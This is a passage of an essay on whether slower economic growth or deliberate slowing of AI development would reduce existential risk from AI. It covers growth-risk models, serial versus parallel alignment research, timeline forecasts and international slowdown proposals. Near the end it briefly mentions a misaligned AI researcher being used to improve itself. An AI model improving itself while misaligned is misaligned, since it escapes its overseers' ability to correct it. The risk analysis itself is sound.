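The result also applies only if growth equally speeds up everything that affects the hazard, a condition that bears directly on Yudkowsky's argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years that have passed, so safety improves at the same rate however fast technology advances. The chance of survival is 37% if technology doesn't grow at all, 14% if it grows as the square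 root of 1 + t, and zero if it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster.

Yudkowsky's argument has the same form, since he thought that developing a theory of Friendly AI required time more than money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast this example with one in which growth usually helps because a government adjusts its safety spending to the danger. Money can clearly buy vaccines and disease monitoring. But if it can't speed up a long chain of insights, greater willingness to pay won't help as much with AI. Their model therefore doesn't settle the dispute about parallelizing.

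The model also requires good policy. Carl Shulman, who studies risks to humanity's long-run future, criticized the first version for treating safety as a choice that humanity makes collectively. He argued that this assumes away almost the whole problem, since a world that decided collectively would have no nuclear arsenals and would have stopped COVID-19 at the start. In the real world, a country or company, however rich, may build something dangerous because it fears falling behind a rival. Buck quoted this criticism in a 2020 comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post by leopold (2019) that announced the first draft.

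Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the effect, but think the policy failure would have to be "severe and lasting". A race to build AI might be such a failure. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find that giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner. The effect of those resources on the risk of doom reverses at a certain market size, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. So more wealth can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the firms compete.

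### Centuries, decades and Bostrom's urn

In the same forum thread, the commenter riceissa asked how the model addressed Yudkowsky's and Dai's arguments. Its graphs covered hundreds of years, while people discussing AI risk usually had the next 20 to 100 in mind. Over the first century of the graphs, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. Alex HT, who had written a summary of the paper, replied that different values in the model could shorten the timescale to decades. But he agreed that if AI came within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth might never arrive.

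Alex HT thought the model had no bearing on Yudkowsky's point about parallelizing. In reply to Dai, he said the resources people spend on safety matter more than the time available, so a "poor and reckless" world wouldn't necessarily gain from delay. This fits the earlier calculations, in which slower growth didn't increase the amount of safety work done unless the two kinds of research parallelized differently.

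Riceissa also asked about Nick Bostrom's analogy between inventing things and drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black one destroys the civilization that draws it. On this view, faster growth is neutral, because it means drawing the same balls sooner, which doesn't change the chance that one of them is black.

Alex HT answered that in the model the danger came from what people produce, and that growth also pays for safety technologies. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the link to production, arguing that technology, not consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. In the 2024 version of the model, the hazard depends on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the urn as a separate case, which they call "transition risk". If technology advances twice as fast and the yearly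 risk doubles, the total risk stays the same, as in the urn, but if the yearly risk more than doubles, faster growth raises the total.

Good policy can change this result too. When progress speeds up, people have more reason to spend on safety, and some measures protect against many dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers any number of risky experiments, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as doubling the speed of progress raises the yearly hazard less than 32-fold at a given level of safety policy. This limit applies only once society has started paying for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation. Until then, the usual twofold limit applies.

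In the next version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. The commenter John_Maxwell had similarly suggested in 2013 that the best speed might be neither very slow nor very fast. The finding that the safest rate is typically positive counts against permanent stagnation, but Yudkowsky's two worlds grow at 1% and 4%, so it doesn't show which of them is safer.

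Whether the other effects of growth matter more depends partly on how dangerous it is to wait. Riceissa thought the risk would drop close to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell replied that existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate would remain. He supposed, for illustration, that the present risk was 1% per century, and guessed that ending growth might lower it to 0.8%. He thought most of the roughly 20% risk that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated for this century would come from later developments.

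Slower AI development prolongs some risks but gives safety researchers more time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both the danger of each month with a given AI system and the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months without removing any steps, so by itself it increases the total risk. It helps only if safety research makes the later systems and steps less dangerous.

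In the earlier example, unfriendly AI arrives 29 years later at 1% growth than at 4%. At Trammell's 1% per century, those extra years would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk from other causes. At the 2024 simulation's 0.1% a year, they would add almost 3 points if none of that risk came from AI. The slower world would be safer if 29 more years of research lowered the risk from AI by more than the added risk from other causes. This comparison leaves out wars short of extinction and richer people's greater willingness to pay for safety, both of which favor faster growth.

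## From slowing the economy to slowing AI

Yudkowsky's argument uses economic growth as a stand-in for the pace of work on AI. In the comments on the post, Kawoomba noted how little of world output goes to research and doubted that growth always pushes research in the same direction. A stagnant economy might push firms to use more advanced technology to remove their remaining inefficiencies, while a boom might set off a flurry of research. Kawoomba found it hard to say which mattered more. Another commenter, roystgnr, thought the question wasn't well defined without specifying what had changed the growth rate, because growth reflects nearly all human activity and can't change while everything else stays the same.

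Where the growth happens also matters. One commenter observed that growth in the poorest countries adds almost nothing to research. RHollerith guessed that, for advances of equal economic value, a better programming language does much more harm than an advance picked at random, but only half to two-thirds as much as an improvement in general-purpose computing hardware.

The Great Stagnation was less reassuring about AI if it did not extend to computing. Dr_Manhattan pointed out that the investor Peter Thiel, a well-known proponent of the stagnation thesis, treated the computer industry as the exception. Dr_Manhattan also thought it unlikely that a boom in other industries would slow AI by drawing money away from software, because machine learning was already closely connected to every industry.

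### Growth and AI since 2013

After 2013, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2021, during the recovery from the COVID-19 recession, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put growth at 2.8% in 2024 and, in an early estimate, at 2.2% in 2025. The agency's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page gives annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026. US growth has thus mostly stayed between the rates in Yudkowsky's two worlds.

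AI research has grown much faster than the economy. Over 13 years, an economy growing 1% a year expands by 14%, and one growing 4% a year expands by 67%. A field whose staff grows 21% a year, the estimated rate for technical AI safety, becomes twelve times as large over the same period.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate could have mattered. It assumes that AI companies would expand their research staff by 30% a year anyway, the low end of the estimate mentioned earlier, and that a richer economy supports proportionally more researchers. After 13 years, a world with 4% growth has 46% more researchers than a world with 1% growth. Companies in the slower world would reach that number about a year and a half later. On these assumptions, three extra points of growth for 13 years bring AI forward by less than 18 months.

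Forecasts for AI are now much earlier than the dates in Yudkowsky's post. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Yudkowsky's example of a bad outcome was unfriendly AI in 2035. His date was only an illustration, and a superhuman AI researcher is not the same event as unfriendly AI, but the 2027 forecast is eight years earlier and follows a period of unremarkable economic growth.

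The new forecast is based mainly on an estimate of AI progress that has little to do with the economy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4%. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

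None of this shows what would have happened if the economy had grown more slowly. With 1% growth, investors might have had less money for chips and data centers, and today's forecasts might point to 2030 or later. AI accelerated while US growth stayed near its trend, which is evidence only against a tight link in which AI speeds up when the economy does.

Causation may also run from technology to growth. The commenter elharo suspected in 2013 that technology drives economic growth more than growth drives technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter on AI and GDP, mostly does not analyze AI that could do every human task, but it cites the economist Robin Hanson's conclusion that such AI would make growth explosive.

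Even then, output may lag far behind AI capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, 4% growth may be a result of advanced AI, and people who watched only GDP would learn of the explosion late.

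### Serial time without GDP

The claim about serial time doesn't depend on any claim about economic growth. In 2013, Rob Bensinger wrote that even an innovation that sped up Friendly AI twice as much as AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless Friendly AI required it. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, used a simple model to defend a similar view in 2022. He was responding to researchers who justified work that advanced AI capabilities by saying it advanced alignment more.

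In Yudkowsky's model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. That could mean 180 people working for five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people working for ten, with a tenth of them doing the right work half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. These four can also be done in parallel, so alignment takes at least 25 years.

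If powerful AI is 26 years away, researchers have one year to spare. A project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AI forward by two years leaves them 24 years, which is too few to finish any of the four long pieces. Gaining two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress can therefore be a bad trade, because people may have been able to do that alignment work later.

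The two lost years matter in this example because the deadline falls almost exactly when the chain ends. If AI is 40 years away, losing two years makes no difference, and if it is 20 years away, researchers are too late anyway. Since Soares's example leaves only one spare year, the year and a half by which growth might have moved AI would be enough to make the researchers late. But nobody knows how long the real chain is. Soares chose 25 years for illustration, though he considered it fast for the kind of work he had in mind.

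He was thinking of new concepts comparable to Einstein's general relativity. As he read the history of science, a field often builds up around slightly wrong ideas until a generation that grew up with them can find better ones. If alignment has to go through this three times, a surge of money and talent in the last five years will come too late. He thought other kinds of work were easier to divide among people. For example, with good enough tools for seeing inside an AI, many people could study how it thinks.

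Readers questioned both halves of the model. One asked whether building powerful AI also involves long serial pieces. If it does, an alignment researcher who contributes only to the parallel part of capabilities research may not bring AI much closer. Another thought people might not need a full theory, because they could learn to align each generation of AI well enough to use its help with the next, provided that alignment stayed ahead of capabilities. Many shorter steps would then replace the 25-year pieces, and the time between generations would matter most.

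The model also helps show where Soares disagrees with Paul Christiano, who had said in 2013 that speeding up everything equally would change nothing. Christiano is right if "everything" includes the four long pieces, since they would shrink along with the deadline, but Soares assumes that they don't shrink.

In 2023, Soares added that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new person able to lead research seemed to set off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's program and Christiano's, and thought that adding a third leading researcher didn't really speed up either. He thought assistants and like-minded colleagues might double a leading researcher's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success.

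As a crude model, he imagined that every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years, so the first solution would arrive 30 years after the first leader began, however many others joined. He acknowledged that real approaches differ in length, so extra people help somewhat. Suppose each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and all the leaders start together. The fastest approach takes 30 years on average with one leader, 24 with four and 22 with nine, so later additions help much less than the first few.

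This is one insider's impression of a small field, and Soares thought that healthy new fields often begin this way. His claim concerns only the people who set research directions, and a field that has settled on a direction can use many more researchers. Growth in the number of safety researchers since 2013 is therefore compatible with slow progress on the serial part, but the staffing figures can't show whether that part exists.

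### Would AI researchers break the bottleneck?

The participants in 2013 were mostly arguing about human researchers. If AI can do research, a company could suddenly have millions of workers, and how well research parallelizes would matter more. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models assume too much by implying that, with enough researchers, technology can advance as quickly as anyone likes. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

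In Trammell's alternative, people can use only a limited amount of research effort at once, but better tools raise the limit. If the limit rises at least as quickly as the number of AI researchers, progress can explode as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

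Part of the ceiling comes from the serial depth of experiments, since some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster-running chips shorten each experiment. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's relief that the speed of individual processors had stopped climbing. Developers have made up for much of the lost speed by using many chips together, but they can't do so for steps that must happen in order.

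The rest comes from coordination, where AIs have an advantage over human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. That would remove much of the burden of training newcomers, which Katja Grace had emphasized in 2013. It might also let alignment researchers' work add up after all, since copies of one researcher would share a direction, though they would also tend to share its mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied, though today they are much less varied than human teams.

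Trammell writes about technology and AI capabilities and doesn't consider alignment separately. When each insight depends on the one before it, the speed and quality of each researcher matter more than the number of copies of an AI researcher. An AI that thought as well as a person and ten times as fast could get through Soares's 25 years of work in two and a half years. Pure theory might benefit more than experimental work, because a training run doesn't finish sooner when the researcher waiting for it thinks faster. In that case, automation would favor alignment, the opposite of what Yudkowsky expected from growth.

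There are reasons to doubt this. Developers can often check an improvement in capabilities by running the new system, whereas a mistaken theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable may look correct until it fails. The AI researchers would also be systems that people don't yet know how to align. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve itself would put humanity in "an extremely bad position".

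Alignment research also has to speed up enough to make up for the earlier deadline. If AI makes capabilities research 1.7 times as fast, the 26 years in Soares's model become about 15. The pieces of alignment research that take 25 years then fit in that time only if AI makes them more than 1.6 times as fast. METR's estimate covers AI progress at one company, so it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up alignment research that much.

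### Proposals aimed at AI

In 2013, the commenter lsparrish asked whether anything could reduce the resources for unfriendly AI without reducing economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that cutting resources for AI specifically would, but noted that much of the research took place at Google and financial firms as well as in universities. Benya estimated that ending all academic AI research would reduce unfriendly AI's advantage in parallel work at least a hundredfold, because companies published less and had much smaller teams than the whole academic field. Companies now lead AI development, so cutting university budgets would have far less effect.

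Recent proposals therefore try to limit the most advanced AI wherever people develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and cap the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

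The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a similar bargain in a detailed scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, governments make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, and explained that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Four months later, the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive two years before the date of the scenario's agreement.

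Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gives a reason close to Yudkowsky's. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he argued that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and to solve the problems it brings. But "we're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, whose reporter argued that even today's AI could support years of growth if AI development stopped. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Because the plan limits AI directly, it allows far faster growth than the 4% that worried Yudkowsky, although an economy that rich would also make it cheaper to break the agreement in secret.

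The AI Futures Project's published plan lets computing power grow and holds back algorithms. In the discussion under its announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought this might gain 15–30 years in many cases. Another commenter pointed out that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect under the published plan, because the hardware to exploit it would already exist. Yudkowsky's 2013 remarks about a world with slow hardware progress support restricting chips.

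Participants in that discussion also disagreed about how to use the extra time. One wanted a longer delay so that technology could make people smarter before they attempted alignment. One of the plan's authors replied that smarter people might also race toward superintelligence faster, much as Yudkowsky had answered those who hoped that growth would produce more geniuses. The author estimated that raising intelligence across the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. On Soares's numbers, a 25-year chain that began in 2022 would end in 2047, so a delay to 2040 would be seven years too short.

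The philosopher William MacAskill wants to be more selective about which AI to slow. His January 2026 Forethought essay *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which he describes as work in progress, applies differential technological development within AI. He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, because progress is likely to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that research. He would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

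Companies could keep developing AI for uses such as cancer screening. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up AI that helps people forecast, weigh policies, reason about ethics and reach agreements. MacAskill hopes this "artificial wisdom" would help human decision-makers keep up for longer. In terms of the 2013 argument, it would improve the thinking done in each remaining year as well as preserving those years.

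His plan depends on separating the two kinds of AI. A reader asked how anyone could clearly distinguish systems that can do AI research from those that can't. In his essay, MacAskill compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though the law can't specify every form of it. He also argues that only a few companies could afford training runs large enough to need close supervision. He is less sure about what happens after training, when a third party might modify a permitted model until it can do what the rules prohibit.
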